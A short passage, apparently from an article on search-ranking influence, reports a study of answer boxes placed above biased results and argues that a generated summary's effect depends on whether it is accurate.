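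Many people now read a generated summary before any link, but the mock results pages mostly had no such summary. *The Answer Bot Effect* tested a similar setup by placing an answer box above biased results. People who saw the box opened 3.35 results on average, compared with 4.25 for those who didn't. Votes for the favoured candidate rose 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

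A summary could therefore weaken the effect of the links' rank, because people open fewer of them. Whether this helps depends on the summary's accuracy. For "can antibiotics cure a cold", an accurate summary could give readers the right answer before they reach the false page, while a false one could keep them from opening the medical review.
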